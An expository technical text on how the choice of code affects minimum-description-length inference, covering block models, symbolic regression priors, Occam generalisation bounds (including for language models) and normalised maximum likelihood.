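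In this *nested* code, the length of the tables grows roughly like B log E instead of B² log E, and the largest number of detectable groups rises to a multiple of N/log N. The table below gives results from Peixoto's approximate formulas for networks with an average of five links per node, equal-sized groups with no links between them, and upper levels that merge groups two at a time.

| Nodes | Flat limit | Nodes per group | Nested limit | Nodes per group |
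|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85 groups | 118 | 400 groups | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 850 groups | 1,170 | 27,000 groups | 37 |

The film-actor network from the Internet Movie Database has about 372,000 nodes and 1.8 million links. Peixoto found 332 groups with the flat code and 971 with the nested one. The flat code can find at most about 940 groups in a network of this size, so it could not have found 971 even if the groups had been perfectly separate. Both codes put films and actors in different groups, and the film groups differ by country, period and genre. The nested code makes finer distinctions of the same kind.

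The nested table may not explain the whole increase, because the figure of 332 comes from the 2012 paper and the 2013 paper also changed the code for the grouping. The older code uses N log B bits, which suits groups of equal size. The newer code records the group sizes, then the grouping's position in a list of all groupings with those sizes. If 10,000 nodes form one group of 9,900 and another of 100, the newer code shortens the grouping's description from 10,000 bits to 817.

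Peixoto also fitted both codes to 33 real networks. Under the flat code, the average group size grew roughly as √E, as the limit predicts, but this trend disappeared under the nested code. The finer resolution didn't produce false groups in Peixoto's simulations, where the nested code returned a single group once the planted structure became too weak.

Later proposals change the table's code in other ways. *Evidence thresholds of collapsed structured block models* (2026) lets the prior include a known cap on how densely different groups link to each other. *Normalized Likelihood Criteria for Model Selection in the Stochastic Block Model* (2026) adds a separate term for each pair of groups. Each term is at least one bit, so the penalty still grows with the square of the number of groups.

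Finding more groups doesn't guarantee that they are the kind the user wanted. In *Using Stochastic Block Models for Community Detection* (2025), Vu-Le, Park and colleagues fitted five block models to 74 real networks, excluding those like the film-actor network, in which links only run between two types of node. Depending on the model, an average of 62.5% to 76.1% of the groups were internally disconnected, meaning they consisted of pieces with no links between them. The nested code reduced this share only slightly, from 76.1% to 72.4% for one type of block model and from 68.8% to 67.6% for another.

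The code may partly explain the disconnected groups, since splitting one lengthens the table. Vu-Le and colleagues found cases where changing the description-length formula could improve connectivity. They also tried splitting weakly connected groups afterwards, which improved accuracy on artificial networks with dense groups but could reduce it when most nodes belonged to large, sparse ones. A disconnected group is an error for someone looking for communities, but not under the block model's definition of a group, which requires only similar patterns of links.

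### A code for formulas

*Symbolic regression* searches for both the form and the constants of an equation that fits the data. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) wrote each formula as a tree, with one node for every operator, variable or constant. They used eight symbols: the variable x, a fitted constant θ, the four arithmetic operations, the reciprocal and powers. These symbols form 5.2 million valid trees of up to ten nodes. They tried every tree, so an incomplete search can't explain their results.

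They gave the lengths in nats. In bits, a formula takes

k log n + Σ log c + Σ log(2|θ|/Δ)

where k is the number of nodes, n is the number of *different* symbols in the formula, and c stands for each whole number that appears in it. The last sum covers the fitted constants. Each takes one bit for its sign, plus enough bits to state its value to a precision of Δ. As with the grid for a coin's chance of heads, the best Δ is the one that makes the total message shortest. It is √(12/I), where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the fit worsens when θ moves away from its best value.

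This code isn't quite prefix-free. The formulas x and θ each have one node and one symbol, so the k log n term gives each of them zero bits and a weight of 1, and together they exceed the Kraft inequality's limit of 1. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that the receiver would need to know each formula's symbols in advance, and that log c bits are too few to encode a whole number. Normalising over the finite list gives a valid prior but doesn't restore the missing bits, which differ between formulas.

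The list of allowed operators can change a formula's length considerably. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) gives the tangent as an example. If the list includes the tangent, tan x has two nodes and two distinct symbols and takes 2 bits. If it doesn't, the curve is written as sin x / cos x, which has five nodes and four distinct symbols and takes 10 bits. The 8 extra bits divide the curve's prior weight by 2^8, or 256.

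Algebraically equal expressions can also differ in length. The Friedmann equation of standard cosmology relates the expansion rate of the universe to redshift, the amount by which expansion has stretched the light from a distant object. If y is the square of the expansion rate and x is 1 plus the redshift, the equation is

y = θ₀ + θ₁x³

The list had no symbol for the number 3, so the program built the cube as x·x·x. This gives the equation nine nodes and four different symbols, which take 18 bits. Writing the cube as a power reduces the equation to seven nodes. If the 3 counts as the same symbol as the fitted constants, the equation then takes 17.8 bits, including log 3 for the value of the 3. Bartlett and colleagues report that this small saving improved the equation's rank to 38th on one data set and 34th on another.

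### Does the Friedmann equation lose?

The first data set had 32 expansion rates estimated from ageing galaxies, and the second had 1,590 supernovae. The formulas that gave the shortest messages were y = θ₀x² for the galaxies and y = θ₀x^x for the supernovae. Desmond converts the differences in message length between these formulas and the Friedmann equation into odds of 1,240 to 1 and 136 to 1 in favour of the formulas.

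Those odds come almost entirely from the code for the formula's structure, which consists of the k log n and log c terms. These terms account for 9.9 bits of the 10.3-bit lead for the galaxies. For the supernovae, they give θ₀x^x a 7.8-bit advantage, but its total lead is only 7.1 bits. Without them, the Friedmann equation would be slightly ahead, even though it has an extra constant to describe.

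The treatment of duplicates also affects the comparison. The 5.2 million trees represent only 134,234 different functions, or about 39 trees per function, and the method keeps the shortest tree for each. With x³ written as x·x·x, reordering the sum and the products gives 40 trees for the Friedmann equation, but only two for θ₀x^x. Adding up the weights of reordered trees, as recommended in an earlier section for duplicate codewords, would therefore shift the odds towards the Friedmann equation by a factor of 20, or 4.3 bits, which is more than half of its deficit on the supernovae.

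Desmond doesn't take the result as evidence against standard cosmology. The winning formulas behave almost like the Friedmann equation over the limited range of the data, and with few or noisy data the method favors simpler formulas even when they are false. In a related study of galaxies, for example, the method favored formulas that behave differently at low accelerations from the known formula used to generate the artificial data.

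### Learning the prior from known equations

The k log n code ignores how the symbols are arranged. For example, sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)) and sin(x₀) + sin(x₁) have the same symbols and both take 10 bits, though physicists often add sines and rarely nest them. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, replaced k log n with -log of a probability learned from 161 scientific equations, 120 from physics textbooks and 41 from Wikipedia pages on equations named after people.

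They used a *Katz back-off model*, a simple language model that estimates each symbol's probability from the symbols above it in the tree. Their version uses only the symbol directly above. If a combination never occurs in the 161 equations, the model falls back on the symbol's overall frequency, so unfamiliar formulas still get some probability.

They first tested both priors on artificial data from five known formulas, with noise half as large as the variation in each formula's values. The program searched all formulas of up to eight nodes.

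| True formula | Simple code | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| √x | Always found | Often ranked third |
| 1.57 + 2.43x | Found with enough data | Found with about 10,000 points |
| -2.13 + 0.13 sin x | Almost always found | Almost always found |
| 1.3 + 0.13√x | Found with enough data | Not found |
| 213.81(1 - e^(-0.547x)) | Needed more data | Needed less data |

The simple code did better on three of the five. The learned prior was at a disadvantage with √x because the training equations contain more powers than square roots, so it often ranked the more general x^θ higher. The learned prior did better on the last formula, which looks like many equations in science.

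For the supernovae, by contrast, the learned prior removed x^x from the top four, and the Friedmann equation, which isn't among the 161, rose to fourth place. It was now only 2.5 bits behind the winner, which means odds of 5.6 to 1 against it. The new winner was x(2x + 1/x)/θ₀, a roundabout way of writing (2x² + 1)/θ₀, perhaps because the list of symbols has no 1. Changing the prior on the constants as well produced another winner, θ₀^(1/(θ₁ + 2x)), which Bartlett and colleagues found unappealing.

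They conclude that the simple code usually does best on standard benchmarks and that a learned prior is promising where there is relevant knowledge to learn from. The benchmarks support the first point. The supernova results are weaker evidence for the second, because nobody knows the true formula and the test was whether the results looked physically reasonable, which clearly favors a prior trained on physics equations.

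The code matters even more when there are hardly any data. Cosmologists use a formula called a potential to describe what drove inflation, a burst of expansion in the very early universe, and they have effectively three numbers to test it with. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) therefore compares results with and without a Katz prior. Desmond reports that the simple code selects exp(-exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the field that drives inflation. Written as the reciprocal of four nested exponentials, this formula has six nodes but only three different symbols, so it takes 9.5 bits.

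With a prior learned from published theories of inflation, the winning formula was θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) for one list of operators and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) for another. These look more reasonable, as Desmond says. But a prior trained on published theories favors formulas that resemble them. If those theories are wrong, three numbers provide little evidence to correct it. *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing* (2026) uses the same kind of learned prior for the distribution of dark matter.

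A program can sample many formulas from the posterior and average their predictions instead of choosing one formula. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to do this. Its averaged predictions were more accurate than those of an older sampling method, but that comparison doesn't show how much averaging protects against a poor prior.

### Priors from large language models

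A large language model can supply a prior for any formula or program written as text. It gives each *token* (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the text before it, and the code length is the sum of the negative logs of these probabilities. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that the sender and receiver must agree on the language model, the division into tokens, the prompt and the formatting rules. Rewording the prompt therefore changes the prior.

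*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) takes its prior over programs directly from a language model's distribution over source code. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), GPT-4 proposes the hypotheses, but a separate formula, which varies by task, weights them by length. The weight is proportional to 1/length for programs that transform lists, to 1/(word count)² for the rules of the game Zendo, and to e^(-word count) for concepts about numbers. The prior odds favor a hypothesis of length 10 over one of length 20 by 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and about 22,000 to 1, respectively.

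Weights of 1/length sum to infinity over all possible programs, so they give a prior only because the language model generates a finite list. Any hypothesis it never generates effectively has zero weight, so the language model is part of the prior even when the formula uses only length.

Taking the weights from the language model avoids an arbitrary formula but makes it harder to keep the code independent of the data. The 161 equations are public, so anyone can check that the Friedmann equation isn't among them, but a large language model's training data probably includes many discussions of that equation, along with analyses of the supernovae. If so, the model's short codeword for the equation would partly reflect the same data that the equation is supposed to explain.

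## What can be guaranteed whatever the code?

If someone fixes a prefix-free code before seeing the data, a rule that has a short codeword and fits the data well will probably predict new data well. This is true of every such code, even a badly designed one, and even if nobody believes the code's prior.

### A rule with no mistakes

Take a rule that labels objects, such as emails as spam or not spam. Its *error rate* is the probability that it mislabels a new object. Suppose that the rule has an L-bit codeword and labels all n training examples correctly, and that these are independent draws from the same source as future objects. Then, with probability at least 1 - δ, its error rate is at most

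(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this result, called the *Occam bound*. A rule with error rate p labels all n independent examples correctly with probability (1 - p)^n, which is at most e^(-np). So any particular bad rule is unlikely to label every example correctly. But the list may contain infinitely many bad rules, so the proof has to bound the probability that at least one of them does.

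We allow a total failure probability of δ and give each rule the share δ × 2^-L. By the Kraft inequality, the weights 2^-L add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. We call a rule bad if its error rate is above the bound for its codeword length. Setting p to the bound makes e^(-np) equal to δ × 2^-L, so each bad rule looks perfect with a probability no larger than its share. The chance that at least one bad rule looks perfect is therefore at most δ.

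With L = 100, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is (69.3 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 7.2%. Ten more bits raise it by about 0.7 percentage points, to 7.9%. The same ten bits would change the rule's prior odds by a factor of 1,024, so the guarantee is much less sensitive to the code than the posterior is. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million also adds little to the bound, about 1.1 points.

The bound covers all the rules at once, so the user can find a rule by any search and needn't check that it has the shortest codeword. Adding three bits to every codeword to name the code lets the user wait for the data before choosing between eight codes, and raises the bound by 0.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues point out that making a list of rules a million times as long adds only about 20 bits to each codeword if all the rules have equal weight. But with 1,000 examples, a rule whose codeword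 is longer than 1,438 bits gets a bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes a way to train neural networks using such a bound. The method restricts the network's parameters to a limited set of values and encodes them with a prefix-free code. Training adjusts the parameters and the set of values together to minimise a version of the bound. A valid description must include the set, since the receiver doesn't have it in advance.

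### Rules that make mistakes

Most useful rules get some training examples wrong. In 2004, Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, used a version of the bound that allows for this. With probability at least 1 - δ, every rule's error rate is at most

training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The proof divides δ in the same way and changes only the bound for a single rule. The probability that a rule's training error is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(-2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ × 2^-L and solving for ε gives the square root.

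For the same 100 bits and 1,000 examples, the square-root formula adds 19 percentage points to the training error. A rule with no training mistakes would therefore get an error limit of 19% from this formula, compared with 7.2% from the other. The square-root formula gives a higher limit because it also has to cover rules that are wrong about half the time, whose training error varies most from sample to sample. Its limit also falls more slowly as data is added. With four times as much data, the 19 points become 9.5, while the 7.2% becomes 1.8%.

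### How fast the chosen model approaches the truth

The Occam bound applies to models that predict labels. For models that give probabilities, Barron and Cover (1991) proved in *Minimum complexity density estimation* that the error is limited by the index of resolvability, which is the smallest value of L(Q)/n + D(P||Q) over the models Q. A model closer to the true distribution P usually takes more bits to encode, so how fast the error shrinks depends on the trade-off between codeword length and closeness to P.

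If the true model has an L-bit codeword, the index is at most L/n. If the true model is a coin whose chance of heads isn't in the code book, a grid with a spacing of about 1/√n comes close enough, and the index is about (log n)/(2n). A smooth density takes longer to learn if the code contains only histograms. Suppose each bar takes c bits. With k bars, the relative entropy falls roughly as 1/k², so the best k grows as the cube root of n and the index shrinks as n^(-2/3). A wasteful code that doubles c raises the index by 59% but doesn't change the exponent.

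Barron later did a similar calculation for neural networks in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*. For a function of d inputs and N examples, the best number of nodes grows as √(N/(d log N)). The bound on the squared error then shrinks as √((d log N)/N), so a hundred times as much data reduces it about tenfold. A description-length criterion can choose the number of nodes from the data and achieve the same rate. Similarly, Barron and Cover's general result is that the method learns nearly as fast as it would if the class containing the truth were known from the start.

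### Why model bits count more than once

These proofs usually need a criterion that gives each bit of the model's codeword more weight than a bit of data, because a false model can fit the data well by luck. If there are 2^L false models with L-bit codewords, each has a chance of at most 2^-L of describing the data in at least L fewer bits than the true model, so one of them may well do so. If model bits count once, that saving is enough to offset the codeword's length. If they count twice, a false model needs to save 2L bits, and the chance that any of the 2^L does so is at most 2^L × 2^-2L = 2^-L.

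The factor of 2 also comes out of the algebra. Let A be the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all outcomes x. It equals 1 if P and Q are the same and is smaller otherwise, so -2 log A measures the distance between them. If the data D are n independent observations from P, the average of √(Q(D)/P(D)) is A^n. Now compute

2^-L(Q) × √(Q(D)/P(D)) / A^n

for every model Q. The averages of these terms add up to at most 1, by the Kraft inequality, so the term for whichever model the method chooses also averages at most 1. Taking logarithms, the average of -n log A for the chosen model is at most the average of

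L(Q) + ½ log(P(D)/Q(D))

The square root halves the data bits but not the model bits, so a method minimises this expression by choosing the Q with the smallest 2L(Q) - log Q(D). The expected distance between the chosen Q and the truth is at most the minimum of 2L(Q)/n + D(P||Q) over all Q.

For the earlier coin, with a 0.6 chance of heads and an 11-bit codeword, the limit on the expected distance after 10,000 tosses is 22/10,000 = 0.0022. The distance between this coin and a fair one is 0.0146, so the method can choose the fair coin at most 15% of the time. The actual rate is far lower, which is typical of bounds that hold for every code.

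Any factor above 1 works, though the measure of distance becomes weaker as the factor approaches 1 (*Improved MDL Estimators Using Fiber Bundle of Local Exponential Families*, 2023). *Risk Bounds on MDL Estimators for Linear Regression Models* (2024) states that the factor is included because Barron and Cover's recipe gives no good bound without it. Zhang (2006), in *From ε-Entropy to KL-Entropy*, gave an example in which model bits count once (a factor of 1) and a small index of resolvability doesn't guarantee fast learning, so the problem isn't just a weakness of the proof. The earlier argument that a fixed code eventually finds the true model still works with a factor of 1, but it doesn't give a rate.

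Some codes have the extra weight built in. Grünwald and Roos state Barron and Cover's condition as a requirement that the weights, each raised to some power below 1, have a finite sum. Elias's gamma code for whole numbers meets it, but the delta, omega and log-star codes don't, because their weights fall too slowly. So these results hold for "any code" only if users of codes like log-star multiply the lengths by something like 1.1.

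Later work removed other restrictions. *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties* (2017) emphasises that the resolvability bound holds at every sample size. *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) derives Barron and Cover's result as a special case of a theorem that covers any bounded loss function.

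### When no model is true

Barron and Cover's theorem assumes that the code contains the true distribution or good approximations to it. Grünwald and Langford showed how badly description-length methods can perform when this assumption fails. They used the ordinary two-part message for classification, which names a classifier and then lists its mistakes. Using this message amounts to assuming that the best classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every object.

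In the construction, one good classifier is wrong, for example, 20% of the time, and infinitely many bad ones are wrong 35% of the time. The bad classifiers are always right on "easy" objects, but on "hard" objects, which make up 70% of the total, each is right or wrong with equal probability, independently of the others.

With 100,000 examples, about 70,000 are hard, and a given bad classifier gets all the hard ones right with probability 2^-70,000. One bad classifier far down the list will get them all right, as in the worst case that Zhu and Srebro later analysed. If the code uses little more than log k bits for the kth classifier, as log-star does, identifying this one takes roughly 70,000 bits, while listing the good classifier's mistakes takes about 72,200. The shortest message therefore uses a bad classifier, however much data there is, and the error rate can stay as much as 16 percentage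 points above the best available.

If the bad classifiers made independent mistakes on all objects, a vote among many of them would usually be right. Grünwald and Langford make each bad classifier wrong slightly more than half the time on the hard objects, so averaging fails as well. The error rate of Bayesian prediction stays at about 35% or higher, even if the good classifier starts with a prior probability of 0.99.

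Bayesian averaging still has a weaker guarantee. Each time it predicts the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to its log loss. Its total log loss is at most that of the good classifier plus a comparatively small amount. If the good classifier's error rate is e, the long-run share of mistakes is therefore at most H(e), the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability e. This limit is 8% when e is 1%, but a useless 72% when e is 20%.

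The code matters here even with unlimited data. If it uses d log k bits for the kth classifier, the construction works only when the bad classifiers' error rate is below H(e)/(2d). With the gamma code, d is 2 and the 20% example no longer fails. But a classifier with a 1% error rate can still lose to one with 2%, and for every fixed d the construction still works at some small error rate. Grünwald and Langford concede that people usually encode more natural rules, for which a sensible code may avoid the problem. They also note that decision trees with a separate error rate in each leaf don't make the false assumption.

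Choosing the rule with the smallest Occam bound avoids the failure. Grünwald and Langford prove that this method approaches the best available error rate for every source of data and every prior that gives each classifier some weight. In the example, they would set δ to 1/n. The bad classifier's 70,000 bits then give it a limit of 49%, while a good classifier with a 10-bit codeword has a limit of about 21%.

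### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and Roos trace the failure to the inequality under which a rival saves K bits over the true model with probability at most 2^-K. When every available model is wrong, the natural substitute for the true model is the one closest to it in relative entropy, but the inequality can fail for that substitute. In the example, a bad classifier has a 2^-70,000 chance of saving 72,200 bits on a typical sample, which is 2^2,200 times the chance the inequality would allow.

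Their remedy is to raise every likelihood to a power η below 1, which multiplies the data bits by η. With a small enough η, a version of the inequality holds again. For Grünwald and Langford's construction, the condition is that η × H(e) is no more than 2e. This allows η up to 0.55 if the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, but only 0.25 if it is wrong 1% of the time. The right η therefore depends on the problem. Grünwald devised an algorithm called Safe Bayes to learn it from the data, which standard Bayesian and MDL methods can't do.

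Counting model bits twice is the reverse of what Quinlan and Rivest did when they doubled the data bits for their decision trees. If a model on the list is true, the method may need twice as much data to reach the same conclusion, because η = 1/2 halves the evidence. Counting model bits twice also doesn't make every code safe, since Zhu and Srebro's formula still allows a poor classifier.

The original construction is artificial, but Grünwald and Roos report that the problem also occurs elsewhere. Grünwald and van Ommen found the same failure in ordinary linear regression. They also showed that with a finite list of model classes, MDL eventually selects the best one but can choose arbitrarily bad ones even when the sample is fairly large. De Heide found the problem in some real data sets.

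### Guarantees for language models

The Occam bound depends on the ratio of the model's description length to the amount of training text. It can therefore still be useful for a large language model, whose description takes billions of bits, because the training text is also huge. Finzi and colleagues assume 20 tokens of training text per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. If each parameter takes 3 bits, the model's description takes 0.15 bits, or about 0.1 nats, per token of text.

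Tokens in a text aren't independent, so earlier researchers treated whole documents as the independent examples. But there are so few documents that they had to compress the model more than a hundredfold, which made it much worse. Finzi and colleagues instead keep each context fixed and ask how well the model predicts a newly drawn next token. They also mix in a small uniform probability for every token, so that no single unlikely token can cause an unlimited loss. The table gives their estimate of how much the loss on new tokens can exceed the loss on the training text, for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

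| Source | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Length of the model's description | 1.22 |
| Mixing in the uniform probability | 0.47 |
| Rounding the parameters to 3 bits | 0.10 |
| Variation in the loss between tokens | 0.03 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

The training loss is around 2 nats, so the guaranteed limit is about 3.8 nats. That is as uncertain as a uniform choice among 45 tokens, compared with 7 on the training text and 50,000 for random guessing (about 11 nats). The limit is loose, but still far below random guessing. An older square-root bound would put the first row at about 2.6.

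The code does matter at this scale. A fourth bit per parameter would lengthen the description by billions of bits, which would add about 0.45 nats to the first two rows.

Finzi and colleagues tested the bound at 4 bits per parameter on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left out the largest model because the rounding failed. Both the bound and the actual loss improved with model size. The first two rows of the table stayed the same, so the improvement in the bound came from smaller rounding errors and less variation in the loss.

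They also tried a description that doesn't list the parameters. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes a piece of text with the current model, both train on it, and they repeat this until the text runs out. The receiver then has both the text and the trained model. Subtracting the bits the final model needs to encode the text from the total sent leaves an estimate of what the model has learned. This estimate grew only as the square root of the number of parameters. The method gave worse bounds than 4-bit parameters for all the models tested, but should overtake them at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The guarantee is less secure, because the amount subtracted should be the length of the text's shortest possible description given the model, which might be smaller.

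The 4-bit guarantee applies only to the rounded and mixed version of the model, and only to new tokens in contexts from the training text. It does not cover new documents or the quality of what the model writes.

### The same guarantee for different rules

Yang and colleagues studied pairs of codes that both satisfy the Occam bound but give shorter descriptions to different rules. Suppose that code B describes every rule in at most C times as many bits as code A. The shortest rule that fits the data under B is then at most C times as long as the shortest under A, because B can also describe the rule selected under A. If C = 2 and the rule selected under A takes 100 bits, the bound with 1,000 examples rises from 7.2% under A to at most 14.2% under B. Doubling the data brings it back to about 7%. The two codes may still select different rules.

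Yang and colleagues apply their guarantee to a language model that does nested calculations, such as doubling 2, squaring the result and adding 1, keeping only the last digit. In the usual *chain-of-thought* method, the model reads everything written so far. In the *recursive* method, it opens a separate context for each subproblem, sees only that context, and passes back only the answer. The recursive code assigns codewords only to rules that use the visible context. Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought model can imitate any such rule with at most a constant factor more parameters, so on data from the same source the two guarantees differ only by about that factor.

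Elsewhere the difference can be large. Their theorem concerns a rule that reads the whole text, fits the training data, and is shorter than every rule that fits the data using only the visible context. Such a rule must change its answer on at least one training example when it receives only the visible context. Otherwise it would fit the training data using only the visible context, and would have to be shorter than itself, which is impossible.

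Both kinds of model were trained on calculations whose full written working took up to 595 tokens, then tested on longer ones. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

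An answer has only ten possible values, so 10% is about what guessing would achieve.

Six experiments tested what the chain-of-thought model had learned. Each planted a misleading clue in the training data in a different way, such as by making an intermediate result always equal the final answer. The recursive model couldn't see the clue. On data like its training data, the chain-of-thought model got at least 99.7% right in every experiment. When the clue no longer matched the answer, its accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and 70% to 99% of its answers followed the clue. The recursive model still got 86% to 99.7% right.

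These networks learned by gradually adjusting their parameters rather than by searching for the shortest codeword, so the experiments illustrate the theorem but don't test it directly. The recursive code also had an advantage because its designers knew which text was irrelevant. If the answers had depended on the hidden text, that code might have had no codeword for the correct rule, but the Occam bound would still have held for any rule selected using it. The bound would hold even if someone had shuffled all the codewords at random before seeing the data, so its validity is no evidence that the code is right.

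## Can the choice of code be removed?

The Occam bound holds for every code fixed in advance, so it doesn't help a statistician choose one. Some methods try to remove that choice. The simplest averages several codes. A more ambitious method, normalised maximum likelihood, replaces the code for a model's parameters with a formula. The most ambitious uses all the programs of a universal computer as codewords.

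### Averaging several codes

Suppose a statistician can't decide between m codes, and code j gives model M the weight w_j(M). The average of the weights is

w(M) = [w_1(M) + w_2(M) + ... + w_m(M)] / m

Suppose m codes each assign a weight to every model, and let w_j(M) be the weight code j gives model M. The average, w(M) = (w_1(M) + ... + w_m(M))/m, is also a valid set of weights, because each code's weights add up to at most 1. The sum in brackets is at least as large as any single term, so w(M) is at least w_j(M)/m for every j. Taking negative logarithms shows that the average needs at most log₂ m more bits to describe M than the best of the m codes, which is 3 bits for eight codes and about 10 for a thousand.

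The table averages the five codes for whole numbers compared earlier (unary, gamma, delta, omega and log-star). The extra length is at most log 5, or 2.32 bits.

| k | Shortest of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 7 | 7.56 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 17.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | 29.64 |

The unary code needs a million bits for the last number, but including it in the average adds at most a third of a bit.

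The same argument gave the earlier limit on a Bayes mixture's log loss. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves that this limit holds against every member of the mixture on every sequence. Grünwald describes a two-part alternative, in which the sender names the best code in log m bits and then uses it. The mixture's code is never longer than this two-part message. Either way, the extra bits hardly matter once the data take many more than log m bits.

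The regression prior that gives every set size equal weight was already an average of this kind, taken over all possible biases of a coin. Its success in Porwal and Raftery's tests supports averaging, but the equal weight it gives to biases close to 1 is also why the full set's codeword was so short.

Averaging therefore moves the choice to the list of codes and their weights. That choice usually matters less, since doubling the length of the list adds only one bit to the guarantee. However, the guarantee limits the length of each codeword and doesn't establish which odds are right. For example, the average of the five codes puts the prior odds of 10 against 1,000 at about 860 to 1, which is only a compromise between the odds under the separate codes. Averaging also preserves any fault that all the codes share, such as wasting codewords on reordered copies of the same equation.

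### Normalised maximum likelihood

The code for a coin's chance of heads needed a grid of values, and the choice of grid could determine which Markov chain was selected. *Normalised maximum likelihood* (NML) needs no grid because it encodes the data with a single distribution for the whole model class.

The standard of comparison is the model in the class that fits the data best, which nobody can know beforehand. If that model would encode the data in 16 bits and the code actually used takes 19, the excess is 3 bits. NML makes the largest possible excess as small as it can be. Its formula is

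P_NML(D) = P(D | best fit to D) / sum over all D' of P(D' | best fit to D')

where D' runs over every data set of the same size. The numerators alone aren't a probability distribution, because each data set gets to choose its own model and the total comes to more than 1. Dividing by the total fixes that.

Two coin tosses show how it works. For two heads, the best-fitting chance of heads is 1, which gives the data probability 1. For two tails, the best fit is 0, which also gives probability 1. For one head and one tail, in either order, the best fit is 1/2, which gives probability 1/4. The values for the four possible sequences add up to 2.5.

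| Tosses | Probability under best fit | NML probability | Excess bits, NML | Excess bits, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| HT | 1/4 | 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.58 |
| TH | 1/4 | 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.58 |
| TT | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 1.58 |

NML's excess is log 2.5 = 1.32 bits in every row, so no other code has a smaller worst case. Any other distribution must give some sequence a lower probability than NML does, since both add up to 1, and its excess on that sequence is more than 1.32 bits. The last column is for a code that averages over all chances of heads with equal weight. Its excess is smaller than NML's on mixed tosses but larger when all the tosses are the same.

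The logarithm of the denominator is the *complexity* of the model class. For 20 tosses the denominator is about 6.3, so the complexity is 2.65 bits. The 15 heads in 20 tosses from the first section take 16.23 bits under the best-fitting coin and therefore 18.88 bits under NML, compared with 19.23 under the five-coin code book. For large samples, the complexity grows by (1/2) log n bits per parameter, as with the coarse grid, but the formula also gives the constant term. For 1,000 tosses, a coin's complexity is 5.3 bits.

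NML gives no advantage to a class that can fit every sequence perfectly. Grünwald's troublesome code, which contained only chains that reproduce the data perfectly, is an example of such a class. If each of the 2^n possible sequences has a model in the class that gives it probability 1, the denominator is 2^n, so the complexity is n bits. NML then uses n bits for every sequence, as the fair coin does.

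A practical drawback of NML is that the user must know the sample size in advance. Grünwald and Roos point out that a Bayesian mixture with *Jeffreys' prior* comes arbitrarily close to NML as the sample grows, without requiring the sample size in advance. For coins, the mixture gives heads on the next toss a probability of (heads so far + 1/2) / (tosses so far + 1).

### What NML leaves to the user

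NML gives one code length per model class, so the user still needs a code for the classes. In the 20-toss example, suppose one class contains only the fair coin and the other contains all coins. The fair coin has no parameters, so its complexity is zero and the tosses take 20 bits. With the class of all coins, they take 18.88 bits. If the two classes have codewords of equal length, the class of all coins gives the shorter total by 1.12 bits, which corresponds to odds of 2.2 to 1. If the fair coin has a 1-bit codeword and the other class a 3-bit one, the fair coin gives the shorter total, at 21 bits against 21.88.

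Grünwald and Roos recommend equal code lengths when there are few classes. Regression has far too many sets of variables for this, so they use the enumeration code with equal weight for every size. NML does not remove this choice, and the user also decides how to divide the models into classes.

A second thing is left open when the denominator is infinite, as it is for most familiar classes of models for unbounded quantities. Suppose the data are measurements with normally distributed errors of known size, and their mean could be any number. If all the measurements shift by the same amount, the best-fitting mean shifts with them and fits equally well, so the total over all possible data is infinite.

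The remedy is a *luckiness function* v, which multiplies each model's likelihood before the best fit is chosen:

P(D) = max over θ of [P(D|θ) × v(θ)] / the same quantity summed over all D'

The function v only has to make the denominator finite; it needn't add up to 1. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) notes that restricting the parameter to a range is a special case, in which v is 1 inside the range and 0 outside.

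With 100 measurements and errors of standard deviation 1, the complexity is 6.3 bits if the mean must lie between -10 and 10, and 13.0 bits if it can lie anywhere between -1,000 and 1,000. The wider range changes the odds relative to a rival class by a factor of about 100, even though the data and the best fit may be the same. Grünwald and Roos find such limits unsatisfactory because nobody can say exactly where to put them. Smoother luckiness functions also require a choice. For example, the lasso, a regression method that shrinks coefficients towards zero, corresponds to a luckiness function that falls exponentially with the size of the coefficients, and the user has to set the rate.

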